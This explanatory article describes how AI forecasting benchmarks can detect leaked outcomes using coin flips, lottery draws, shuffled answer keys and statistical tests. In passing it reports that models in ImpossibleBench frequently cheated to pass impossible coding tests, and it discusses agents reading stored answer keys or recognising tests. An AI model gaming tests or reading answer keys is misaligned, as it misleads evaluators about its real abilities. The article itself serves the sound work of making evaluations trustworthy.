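# How AI Forecasters Come to Beat Chance on Unpredictable Events: Finding and Closing the Leaks

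## Why beating chance on an unpredictable event points to leakage

AI forecasting systems assign probabilities to events, such as a party winning an election or a share price rising. Many combine a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate more text, with tools such as web search. Evaluators score these systems by comparing their probabilities with what happened. The score is meant to measure foresight, but a system can also score well if it has access to the outcomes. To check for this, evaluators can include events that nobody could predict from the information the system is allowed to use, such as fair coin flips. If the system beats chance on those events, information about the outcomes has probably leaked to it.

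Suppose a laboratory flips a fair coin 200 times, stores the results, and a week later asks a model with web search and file access to call each flip. The model gets 120 right, where guessing would get about 100. This could be luck, although guessing reaches 120 or more in only about three of every thousand such tests. The flips could be lopsided. If 120 of them landed heads, a model that always calls heads gets 120 right. The scoring program could be at fault, for instance by counting the better of two attempts. Information about the results could also have reached the model.

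Skill is not on this list because skill means getting more out of the available information, and nothing the model is allowed to use bears on whether flip 37 landed heads. Even the best forecaster should therefore expect 100 correct answers, the same as someone guessing at random.

That argument depends on what the model may see. A coin flip obeys Newtonian mechanics, and its apparent randomness comes from small differences in how it starts. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) collected 350,757 flips from 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coins landed on the side they had started from 50.8% of the time. For the average flipper, knowing the starting side adds fewer than two correct calls in 200. One person's coins, however, landed on the starting side in 1,682 of 2,800 flips, or 60.1%. A forecaster who knew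 the starting sides of that person's flips could expect to call about 120 of 200 correctly without any leakage. The flippers also started each flip from the side on which the last one had landed, so a list of questions that ran in order and revealed earlier results would also reveal the starting sides. These flips are therefore unpredictable only if the model sees neither the starting sides nor the earlier results.

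### The terms

An *unpredictable event* is one whose outcome nobody can predict better than its base rate from the information the forecaster is allowed to use. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs among events of that kind, such as one half for a fair coin landing heads. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the allowed information the information set and counts a forecast as admissible only if it depends on that set alone.

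*Leakage* occurs when a forecaster receives information about the outcome that the test should have withheld. The route that information takes, such as a search result, a file or the starting number of a random number generator, is a *leakage channel*.

The coin test is a *backtest*, which asks for forecasts, as of a past date, of events that have since resolved. *Resolution* is when an outcome becomes known and evaluators can score the question. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that waiting for live questions to resolve can take months or years. Researchers therefore use backtests instead. In a backtest, the outcomes already exist somewhere while the model is answering, so evaluators set an *information cutoff*, the date after which information is off limits for a given question. The *harness* is the software that presents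 the questions, gives the model its tools and scores its answers. It has to enforce the cutoff, and it often stores the outcomes as well.

A coin flip in such a test serves as a *negative control*, an item on which a sound system should score at chance. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives that generative AI produces in science, describes a good negative control as one that runs the case in which the claim is false and checks that the supporting result does not appear. In forecasting, the claim is that a system can foresee events from permitted information, and the supporting result is a score above chance. The claim is false by design for coin flips, so an above-chance score on them shows that a system can beat chance on the test without foreseeing anything.

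Evaluators usually score probabilities with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. Always saying 50% gives 0.25. For a fair coin, stating any other probability *p* gives an expected score of 0.25 + (*p* − 0.5)², which is worse. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score could miss that a model makes more correct calls than chance would produce. A model that makes its 120 correct and 80 wrong calls with complete certainty scores 0.40, much worse than always saying 50%. The same calls at 60% confidence score 0.24.

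### The error that permitted information cannot explain

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give the argument a formal statement. They write the outcome as a sum:

Yₜ₊₁ = μ(Xₜ; I) + εₜ₊₁

Here Yₜ₊₁ is the outcome, which becomes known at time t+1. Xₜ is the text the forecaster works from at time t, such as the question and some background. I is the permitted information, none of which became available after time t. The term μ(Xₜ; I) is the average outcome to expect given Xₜ and I, which is the best prediction anyone could make from them. The remainder, εₜ₊₁, is the irreducible error. It is independent of Xₜ and I, so no forecast computed from them can correlate with it.

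The model's actual forecast carries a hat, μ̂, because it only approximates the best prediction. Sarkar and Vafa use the name "lookahead bias" for the case in which

Cov(μ̂(Xₜ; I), εₜ₊₁) ≠ 0

where Cov is the covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when they show no linear relation. A forecast that covaries with the error has drawn on something outside the permitted information.

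For the coin, let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction μ is 0.5 on every flip, so the error ε is +0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, and all the variation in the outcome is in the error. Suppose the set holds 100 heads and 100 tails and the model is right on 60 of each, forecasting 1 when it calls heads and 0 when it calls tails. The covariance between forecast and error is then 0.05. Perfect knowledge would give 0.25, and guessing gives zero in the long run. A model that always forecasts heads has a covariance of exactly zero, even if 120 of the 200 flips were heads, because a constant cannot covary with anything. The condition therefore distinguishes leakage from a lopsided set, which a count of correct calls cannot do. The evaluator still needs a significance test, because a guesser's covariance over any particular 200 flips will differ a little from zero by luck.

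Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, add a simple model of how the error gets into the forecast:

μ̂ₜ = μ(Xₜ) + γ Lₜ εₜ₊₁

The formula was designed for outcomes that a language model has memorised from its training text, but the algebra also works for other leakage channels. It gives the expected squared error as Var(ε)(1 − γLₜ)², where Var(ε) is the variance of the error without leakage, Lₜ is how much of a given outcome the model has memorised, and γ is how much that memory enters its forecasts. Both Lₜ and γ range from 0 to 1. For a fair coin, Var(ε) is 0.25, so without leakage the expected error is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who always says 50%. If half of the error leaks (γLₜ = 0.5), the forecasts for heads become 75% before every head and 25% before every tail, and the Brier score drops to 0.0625.

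Since Lₜ can differ from item to item, a very uneven leak may not show in the overall figure. A model that had obtained 40 of the 200 results and guessed the other 160 would also get 120 right on average, 40 from the leak and 80 from guessing.

### What a score at chance leaves open

Sarkar and Vafa call their tests one-sided. Beating chance establishes leakage if the event really is unpredictable and the evaluator has ruled out luck, an unbalanced test set and faulty scoring. But leakage may still be present when a model scores at chance.

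The equation of Gao and colleagues shows one reason. The leaked term is zero when Lₜ is zero, but also when γ is zero, meaning the model has the outcome but doesn't use it. For example, an agent (a model that acts through tools in several steps) may be allowed to read the results file but never open it during the test. With a different prompt, or in next month's version of the model, the agent might open it.

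A channel can also leak answers to other questions but not to coin flips. A search tool that wrongly returns pages from after the information cutoff will find nothing about flip 37, because nobody writes news articles about a laboratory's flips, but it may reveal the result of every election in the question set. *Phantom Evidence* gives a related warning that shallow controls underestimate how often the right answer appears when the claim is false. A small leak can also be hidden by chance variation. If the model had obtained four of the 200 results, its expected score would be 102 correct calls, which guessing often produces.

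### Unpredictable by construction, or only by assumption

The stronger the case that an event was unpredictable, the more strongly beating chance on it points to leakage. For some events, that case rests on a physical or cryptographic process. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a public Randomness Beacon that publishes random values in pulses and draws on a quantum generator based on photon detection. The service can also mix in outside values that anyone can verify, which proves that those pulses did not exist before a certain time. A forecaster has no information that would help predict a pulse before it is published, but anyone can retrieve it online afterwards. Past pulses are therefore useful in a backtest, because a model that "predicts" one has looked it up or received it some other way.

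An event designed to be random can still be predictable if the design fails. Verdict, a technology news site, calls the Hot Lotto fraud the most infamous abuse of a single source of randomness, and the man at its centre was an information security director in the lottery business. But an evaluator can inspect a random number generator and check who controlled it, which is not possible with an election.

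For close elections and next-day share prices, unpredictability is an assumption about the world, and the algebra shows what happens when it is wrong. Let *m* be the prediction that the evaluator takes to be the best possible, say 50%. The evaluator then treats Y − *m* as the error, but

Y − *m* = (μ − *m*) + ε

and a forecast can covary with either part. Covariance with ε is leakage. Covariance with μ − *m* is skill, since it comes from permitted information that the evaluator thought worthless. With the coin μ equals *m* and the skill term drops out. With an election it may not.

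Sarkar and Vafa relied on this kind of assumption when they took a language model's 70–80% accuracy on close US House races as evidence of leakage. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether chance decides such races. In *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, Caughey and Sekhon (2011) studied House elections from 1942 to 2008 and found that the incumbent party won almost three-quarters of the closest ones. The narrow winners also tended to have more money and experience, and *Congressional Quarterly* had usually rated them the favourites before the vote.

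In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Erikson and Rader (2017) reanalyzed the same data, in which the incumbent party had won 59 of the 85 closest races, and concluded that the pattern was probably a fluke. When they compared only races where the same party held the seat, narrow winners and narrow losers looked alike on nearly every measured characteristic. A real effect would also require incumbents to sense a deficit too small for any poll to detect and then overcome it.

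Their case is persuasive as political science but less reassuring to an evaluator. The rule "pick the incumbent party" gets 69% of those 85 races right whether the pattern is real or accidental, just as always guessing heads does well on a set of flips that landed mostly heads. Sarkar and Vafa used later races, from 2014 to 2022, so the 69% figure does not explain their result away. But they gave the model the candidates' biographies, which usually reveal who holds the seat. An evaluator should compare the model's accuracy with the incumbent rule's on the same races before attributing the result to leakage.

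Share prices raise the same difficulty. The efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices quickly absorb all available information, which would make the next day's movement nearly unpredictable. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had an AI agent search the web and score about 1,000 large US companies every trading day from April 2025. The 20 stocks it ranked highest each day returned roughly 50% over nine months, against 26% for the index. The researchers collected every forecast before the market opened, so there was no outcome to leak. The result may still be luck, because the paper is preliminary, the period was short, and the agent showed no ability to pick losers. Yet if the same returns had appeared in a backtest, an evaluator who took prices to be unpredictable would have wrongly reported leakage.

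Beating chance by a small margin on unpredictable events is a reason to look for a leak, but little more. A large margin is harder to explain by skill. If an agent correctly predicted the direction of share prices on nine days out of ten, even people who doubt that markets are efficient should suspect a leak.

Outcomes can leak to a forecaster through a few channels. A web search can return pages that already contain the outcome, even with a date filter. The model may remember the outcome from its training text. The wording, dates, order or metadata of the questions can reveal it. If a program generated the outcomes, a forecaster that has the program's starting number can compute them in advance. An agent with tools may have access to the answer key, the stored list of correct outcomes.

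## Choosing events that test each leakage channel

A control event can reveal a leakage channel only if that channel could have carried the event's outcome to the model. The laboratory's 200 coin flips, for example, can test access to the results file but not web search. The channels an event can test depend on where its outcome was recorded, and on whether the outcome existed before the model's *training cutoff* (the stated end date of its training data) and before the run, when the model answers.

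### Public draws

The opening coin toss of Super Bowl LX, in February 2026, was a random event with a large audience. Polymarket's betting market on the toss had 1,297 traders and a volume of $1 million, according to Struct's *Big Game*, a page on a site that tracks such markets. Sports Illustrated's *Super Bowl Coin Toss Opening Odds* describes the toss as one of the game's most popular side bets.

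For a model trained on text up to the summer of 2026, the toss is a public draw from before the training cutoff. The model may remember the result, or its search tool may find it. For a model whose training data ends in 2025, the toss is a public draw from after the cutoff, and only search can supply the result. An evaluator who compares several models therefore needs draws that fall on the same side of every model's cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits ordinary questions this way, with 1,942 that resolved before the cutoffs of all three models it tested and 827 that resolved after.

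Draws chosen to fall after a model's cutoff should fall well after it. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark of questions about future events, warn that published cutoffs are estimates and that later stages of training may add newer knowledge. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff. Even then, four of the five models did better on the older questions, though none could have memorised the answers. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to models legitimately knowing more about the period close to their cutoff. Such knowledge doesn't help predict a fair coin, so it couldn't explain a model without search beating chance on tosses from before its cutoff.

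### Private draws and late draws

The laboratory's flips are private draws, which the evaluator makes and stores before the run, so neither training text nor the web contains them. They test whether the model can reach the answer key and whether the questions or their metadata reveal the results. If a program made the draws, they can also test whether the model can work out the results from the random seed. To cover both cases, an evaluator can flip a real coin for half of the items and use the harness's own random number generator for the rest.

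A language model should not make the draws. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) had language models write sequences of 20 coin flips, then trained a simple statistical model to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. For most of the language models, the statistical model's error was clearly below the 0.25 that a fair coin would give. A forecaster could beat chance on such flips by learning the language model's patterns, without any leak.

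The wording of the questions also needs balancing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a guesser sees two texts and picks the one whose author had a given secret word in mind, so chance is 50%. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because several models strongly favoured one position. The equivalent for coin flips is to ask about heads in a randomly chosen half of the questions and about tails in the other half. A tendency to answer "yes" then doesn't improve a model's score.

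The evaluator can also make the draw after locking the model's answers so that nobody can change them unnoticed. The outcome doesn't exist when the model answers, so no search engine, file or memory can contain it. If the model still beats chance by more than luck plausibly explains, either the generator was computable in advance, someone or something edited the answers after all, or the scoring is wrong. A few late draws are worth including in any test, because if the model beats chance on them, the evaluator knows to check these three things before suspecting search or memory.

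### Shuffled labels

The fifth kind of control uses real questions with false answers. The evaluator stores the true outcomes securely elsewhere and replaces the answer key with a copy in which the outcomes are shuffled among the questions. A model that forecasts well, remembers the news or finds it online will tend to predict the true outcomes. Only a model that has read the key, or something derived from it, will match the false answers more often than chance.

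If 60 of 200 questions resolved Yes and 140 resolved No, shuffling the answers changes the label on about 84 questions. A model that answers Yes to 60 questions chosen at random will match the shuffled key on about 116. A model that answers every question correctly will also match on about 116, because shuffling leaves that many labels unchanged. A model that copies the shuffled key will match on all 200.

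The evaluator has to shuffle before the run. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security software for language models, describes an easier check that scores existing predictions against shuffled labels. The paper takes the fall to chance as confirmation that no information tied to individual items had leaked. But a system that had copied the original answer key would also fall to chance, because the shuffled labels did not exist when it answered. The check is still useful for finding the chance score, which on this benchmark was an F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 84.44%, because most items belonged to one class.

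Researchers who train classifiers often shuffle the labels and then retrain. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling reduced average accuracy on a three-way task to 0.332, almost exactly one third. A forecasting system that does not train on the test questions has nothing to retrain, so *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, is a closer model. The researchers corrupted the stored correct answers and recomputed the detector's inputs, which did not change. An agent's answers vary from run to run even when nothing else changes, so an evaluator testing an agent has to compare rates of agreement.

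A false key must also be believable. If it lists a 2% event as having happened, an agent that reads it may trust its own judgement instead, and the test will miss the leak. Shuffling outcomes only among similar questions reduces this problem. *ReplayLens* (2026), an audit of how agents use past outcomes, shuffles labels within 192 separate blocks, which keeps the number of each label in a block unchanged. A forecasting test could group questions into blocks by topic or by market price range.

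If a forecaster scores at chance on shuffled labels, that rules out leaks only from the answer key and anything derived from it. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) similarly cautions that its own shuffling tests do not cover every leakage mechanism.

The table shows which channels each kind of event can test. It assumes that public draws are physical and that nobody can reproduce the shuffle. It also assumes that the evaluator writes the questions about public draws without using the results, and keeps those results off the harness until scoring.

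| Control event | Memory from training | Web search | Question set and metadata | Seed | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public draw before the training cutoff | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Public draw after the training cutoff, before the run | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Private draw stored before the run | No | No | Yes | If a program made the draw | Yes |
| Draw made after answers are locked | No | No | No | If a program made the draw | No |
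| Real questions with shuffled labels | No | No | If derived from the shuffled key | No | Yes |

### Draws that nobody wrote about

A "yes" in the table means that the channel could carry the outcome. Whether it does depends on how much was written about the outcome. Zhang and Stadie measured this for memory by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, with the outcomes removed from one copy's documents. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Where the documents contained no outcome, the two copies scored about the same. The result of a village raffle may not appear in any document, so a chance-level score on it is almost no evidence of whether the model remembers election results.

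A public draw tests for leaks through search only if the search tool can find its result. Before relying on a draw, the evaluator should check this by running the tool without any date restriction. If the tool doesn't find the result, a chance score on that draw is no evidence that the date filter works. Even a result that the tool finds may appear only on a results page, whereas an election result also turns up in later profiles, timelines and commentary. A filter could block the results page but let those later pages through.

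The Super Bowl has only one opening coin toss a year, so a sizable test needs lotteries too. Poland's Lotto, which draws six numbers from 49, held 39 draws between June and August 2026. Whether the six numbers add up to an even total is almost exactly a 50–50 question, and a model that finds the numbers can answer it easily. Asking one question per draw gives fewer items than asking several, but it avoids correlated answers. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the danger of correlation with a presidential election, where a forecaster who bets on one winner and answers every related question to match has an even chance of an excellent score.

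### Upsets and share prices

Sports results and share prices are plentiful and well documented, but they are partly predictable. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models forecast the tournament's 104 matches before they were played. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Such agreement is to be expected when the favourite is obvious. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) accordingly measures models against the betting line rather than chance. The betting line is also the better baseline for a leak test, though a model that beats it slightly may be forecasting football well rather than using leaked information.

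Even questions chosen for their uncertainty are partly predictable. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) dropped markets priced below 10% or above 90%. On the remaining questions, the opening market prices had a Brier score of 0.215, where lower is better, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50%.

Selecting events afterwards because their outcomes surprised everyone breaks the test, even though leaked information helps most on those events, as Zhang and Stadie show. Suppose bookmakers correctly give the favourite an 80% chance in each of 100 matches, and the favourite loses 20. A forecaster who says 80% every time has a Brier score of 0.16 across all 100 matches. On the 20 upsets alone, that score worsens to 0.64, while a model that always backs the outsider gets every match right and appears to have had access to the results. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) cites Gneiting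 and Ranjan's general result from 2011 that any weighting of forecasts by what later happened distorts the evaluation.

Selection should therefore use only what was known before the event. The price limits in *ForecastGym* meet this condition. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) builds its questions from resolved Polymarket events and filters them partly by the market's earlier probability for the outcome that occurred. This filter may be reasonable for finding events to learn from, but in a set of controls it could make an event's inclusion depend on its result.

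### Mixing controls with ordinary questions

Control questions should resemble the other questions closely enough that the agent works on them in the same way. An agent asked about a coin flip may answer 50% without opening a page or a file, so the control can't reveal a leak. On an election question, the same agent might search for ten minutes and find the result.

Templates help disguise chance events among ordinary forecasting questions. Karger and colleagues generate many of their questions from fixed wordings, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, and take an equal number from each source. *FutureX* (2025), a live benchmark for forecasting agents, fills the blanks in its templates with randomly chosen dates, ranks and shares. An evaluator can add a lottery as one more source, with the same fields and a similar spread of dates. Public draws need little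 disguise. For example, Polymarket's terms for the Super Bowl coin toss cover cancellation, postponement and a second flip, much like the terms of any other market.

Private draws are harder to hide, since nobody outside the laboratory would ask about them. The evaluator could invent a council vote in a fictional town and decide it by coin flip, but an agent that searches for the town will find no trace of it and may conclude that the question is a test. The invented background also gives the agent false information to reason from. The evaluator could instead strip down the ordinary questions until they resemble coin flips, but this removes permitted information and so understates the model's skill. It is probably better to accept that private draws look odd and rely on shuffled labels for the answer key, since those questions are ordinary. Controls also take space from other questions, and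 200 coin flips would fill a fifth of a 1,000-question set, the size that Karger and colleagues use.

### The gap in published practice

Searches of the published literature found no forecasting benchmark that reports scores on events that are random by construction. According to Xu and colleagues, the leakage controls now in use are auditing data, splitting questions by date, and running consistency checks that don't depend on outcomes.

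Some benchmark builders have discarded random events that they could have used to test for leaks. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) filtered about 10,000 prediction-market questions down to 392. It gives "Daily coinflip" as an example of a question that provides no real signal of forecasting ability. That question would have made a good control because it cannot measure skill. The test did have a leak to check for, since its news search sometimes returned articles from after the date limit.

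The closest substitutes for random events each test only some of the leakage channels. To test search, *FutureX* repeated its questions on 30 events a week after they had resolved, and Tao and colleagues reran their original queries once the outcomes were known. Both show what a search tool can find, but the events were not random, so a good score could still partly reflect skill. To test memory, Sarkar and Vafa used close elections. *FutureX* also has a tier of highly volatile events, which are hard to predict but not random.

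Two benchmarks outside forecasting use tasks where honest success is either impossible or has a known rate. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Leading models frequently passed by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives a model the four answer options of a legal exam question without the question, eight times in shuffled order. Guessing should get fewer than one item right all eight times, but there were 1,419 such items.

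*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) used materials close to those needed for a leakage test. It compared lottery picks from six AI systems with archived Polish Lotto draws, but it tested how evenly the picks were spread over the numbers 1 to 49, not whether they matched a draw. One of the six, Perplexity's Sonar, searches the web by default, so asking it to "predict" a past draw would have tested its web search.

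## Setting the chance baseline and testing the excess

The earlier figure of about three in a thousand, the chance that a guesser calls at least 120 of 200 fair flips correctly, comes from the binomial distribution. The number of correct guesses has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so a score of 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The exact probabilities of 120 and every higher score add up to 0.0028, which is the one-sided p-value.

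A one-sided test makes sense because leaked outcomes normally raise the score. But a score of 80 would be just as unlikely under guessing and would also need an explanation. For example, if the harness had swapped heads and tails in its answer key, a model that found the true results elsewhere would score far below 100.

### How large a leak the test can detect

Evaluators often call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. With 200 flips, that takes 113 correct calls. A model whose true accuracy is 55% gets that many only about 36% of the time, so the test would usually miss it. The chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of flips needed for that is roughly

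n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5)]²

where *a* is the model's true accuracy, 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power. For an accuracy of 55%, the answer is about 620 flips.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, suggests that when the number of questions is fixed, researchers calculate the smallest effect the test can reliably detect, to help decide whether it is worth running. With 200 coin flips, a test can reliably detect an accuracy of about 59% or higher.

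Accuracy also gives an estimate of how much leaked. If the model fully knows a share *L* of the outcomes and guesses the rest, it gets all of the known ones right and half of the others:

accuracy = L + (1 − L)/2 = 0.5 + L/2

An accuracy of 60% therefore implies that 40 of the 200 outcomes, or 20%, leaked. But the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 53% to 67%, so the leaked share could be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

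| True accuracy | Share of outcomes leaked | Flips needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | about 150 |
| 55% | 10% | about 620 |
| 52.5% | 5% | about 2,500 |
| 51% | 2% | about 15,500 |

Halving the leaked share roughly quadruples the number of flips needed. Counting correct calls is therefore a poor way to find small leaks.

### What stated confidence adds

If the model also outputs probabilities, the evaluator can look for a small leak directly. Suppose a well-calibrated model has the results of 40 flips and no information about the other 160. It will put 40 forecasts near 0% or 100% and the rest at 50%, for a Brier score of 0.20. If it instead has a faint hint about every flip, and the hints are right 60% of the time, it will put all 200 forecasts at 40% or 60%, for a Brier score of 0.24. In both cases, it should make about 120 correct calls.

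To tell them apart, the evaluator can set a confidence threshold before the test, such as 95%, and count how many calls above it are correct. A guesser would get 40 out of 40 right about once in a trillion attempts. Even ten leaked results would stand out, since a guesser gets ten out of ten right once in 1,024 attempts. Those ten results would raise overall accuracy to only 52.5%, which takes about 2,500 flips to detect reliably.

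Overconfidence makes the leak harder to detect but doesn't necessarily hide it. If the model were also 95% sure of 60 of its guesses, it would be right on about 70 of its 100 confident forecasts, which is still far above chance.

Low confidence can also hide a large leak. If a leak removes 30% of the error on every flip, as defined by the earlier equation, the model gives heads a 65% chance before every head and a 35% chance before every tail. All 200 forecasts are then on the correct side of 50%, though each looks like a weak hunch. Zhang and Stadie calculate that such a leak yields 51% of the improvement in Brier score that full knowledge would. The formula for the leaked share would put the leak at 100% here, because it assumes that the model either knows an outcome or guesses it.

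### Many tests and the best of many runs

Evaluators usually run more than one test. Testing nine models on three sets of flips makes 27 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each result then needs a p-value below 0.00185, which requires at least 121 correct calls out of 200, one more than the laboratory's 120. Holm's method starts with the same threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others, so it detects more real effects at the same overall risk of a false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It suits a first screening, when the evaluator will retest the flagged results.

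A correction for multiple testing works only if it includes every test, even those the evaluator doesn't report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across all the comparisons a user runs, so users can't weaken the correction by selecting only a few.

Models tested on the same flips can also beat chance together by luck. If most of them tend to call heads, a set of 200 flips with 110 heads raises all of those models' scores. Five models above chance may then reflect a single coincidence. To account for this, the evaluator can generate 200 new fair outcomes, score every model's stored answers against them, record the highest score, and repeat this thousands of times. If the best simulated score matches or beats the best real score in 8% of the repetitions, the corrected p-value is 0.08. This accounts for the number of models and any similarity between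 their answers.

Picking the best of many runs inflates a score in the same way. If one guesser takes the 200-flip test 20 times, with new flips each time, its best score will average about 113. The chance that at least one run reaches the 5% mark is 54%. An evaluator who sees only that run might report a leak.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this inflation on 14 public benchmarks and found that luck had added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models, the estimate was 0.9 points, slightly more than the median gain of 0.8 points by which a new model took the lead there in 2025. The method repeatedly resamples the tasks and re-ranks all the models together, which preserves the correlation between models.

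Developers can add to the problem by testing privately and publishing selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this for Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models from users' votes. In the simulation, a developer who tested 20 versions and published the best one gained about 50 rating points. In a leak test, the tester can easily check for luck by flipping the coin another 200 times and retesting the system from the winning run. If that system was only lucky, it will probably guess about 100 correctly this time.

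### Repeated answers and related outcomes

Asking a model the same question several times adds less evidence than asking it as many independent questions. Suppose a model answers each of the 200 flips 13 times, giving 2,600 answers. If it always repeats its first answer, the 2,600 answers provide no more evidence than the first 200. The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect, which for 13 repeats is 1 + 12ρ, where ρ measures how similar the answers to one question are. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and measures. Design effects in that range would make the 2,600 answers equivalent to between about 210 and 1,080 independent ones.

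Repeats do help when a model's answers vary, because they average out the randomness in its guesses. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2% to 7.5%. But repeats cannot average out the luck in how the coins landed. An evaluator with time for 2,000 answers is usually better off asking about 2,000 different flips than asking ten times about each of 200.

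Related outcomes also reduce the evidence, as when one election settles many of the questions. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The evaluator should also calculate uncertainty from the periods rather than the questions, because 100 questions about four elections may be closer to four pieces of evidence than to 100.

### When guessing does not score 50%

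A guesser averages 50% on fair coin flips, but on a particular set its expected score depends on how that set turned out and how it guesses. If a share *h* of the outcomes are heads and the model calls heads a share *c* of the time, without knowing anything about individual flips, its expected accuracy is

c·h + (1 − c)(1 − h)

Chance accuracy is 50% if heads make up half of either the outcomes or the model's calls. Otherwise it can be higher or lower. On a set with 60% heads, a model that has no leak but calls heads 84% of the time scores 56.8% on average. That is about 114 correct out of 200, enough to pass a test against 50% at the 5% significance level.

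Language models do guess this unevenly. The 2024 study *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* asked several models to flip a single coin. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, answered heads all 660 times at temperatures from 0 to 1 (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are).

Newer models can still favor one side when asked to flip a coin. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, with 50 flips per model and language. In English, GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 34%. In Chinese, both were close to even, at 54% and 52%. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a baseline across models, or even across languages for the same model.

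The same problem appears beyond coins. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested models on 448 problems that call for a random answer, such as drawing a number from a named distribution or stating how many of six unreliable components might fail. Each model answered every problem 100 times, and the researchers tested whether its answers could have come from the true distribution. The best model passed on 33% of the problems, while an ordinary random number generator passed on all of them. Many models kept repeating a few answers. This is hard to see in a small sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 98% of the problems when the researchers looked at two answers per problem, but on only 5% when they looked at 100.

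A model may give the same answer every time if one answer is even slightly more likely. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise, and the models answered "0" nearly every time. Poland's Lotto could lead to the same behaviour. Because 25 of its 49 numbers are odd, the drawn numbers are more likely to have an odd total than an even one, by about one part in 7,000. A model that worked this out might answer "odd" for every draw, and its score would then depend only on how many totals happened to be odd.

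Tools and question format also change how a model guesses. Yang and Zhang report that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right proportions when asked to generate the answers with code, so an agent that can run code may guess more evenly than the same model without tools. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When asked for 1,000 draws in separate requests, ten of them failed on every distribution. When asked for all 1,000 in one response, the models had a median pass rate of 7%. An evaluator should measure the guessing baseline with the same tools and format as the test.

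Balancing the wording of the questions, as described earlier, removes most of the benefit a model gets from favouring one answer. *BayesBench* (2026) has models predict coin flips by answering A or B, and similarly swaps which letter stands for heads so that a preference for A cancels out. If a question set is already unbalanced, scoring the model's stored answers against shuffled outcomes gives the baseline, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how far luck can move the score.

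The chance baseline also depends on the scoring rule. If the harness scores the better of two independent guesses, the baseline for a fair coin is 75%.

### Models that cannot know the outcome

For economic and political events, even a balanced set and a correction for favourite answers may not be enough. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked language models whether US economic growth was above or below 2% a year, according to the first official estimate, in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. They gave the models only the date. A date doesn't reveal the growth rate, so a high score would seem to show that a model remembers the figures.

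The researchers measured how strongly each model leaned towards "above" and scored the results by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model leans more towards "above" for a randomly chosen quarter with growth above 2% than for a randomly chosen quarter with growth below 2%. Random leanings give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Favouring "above" equally on every date doesn't raise the score, so the AUC already removes the simplest kind of answer bias.

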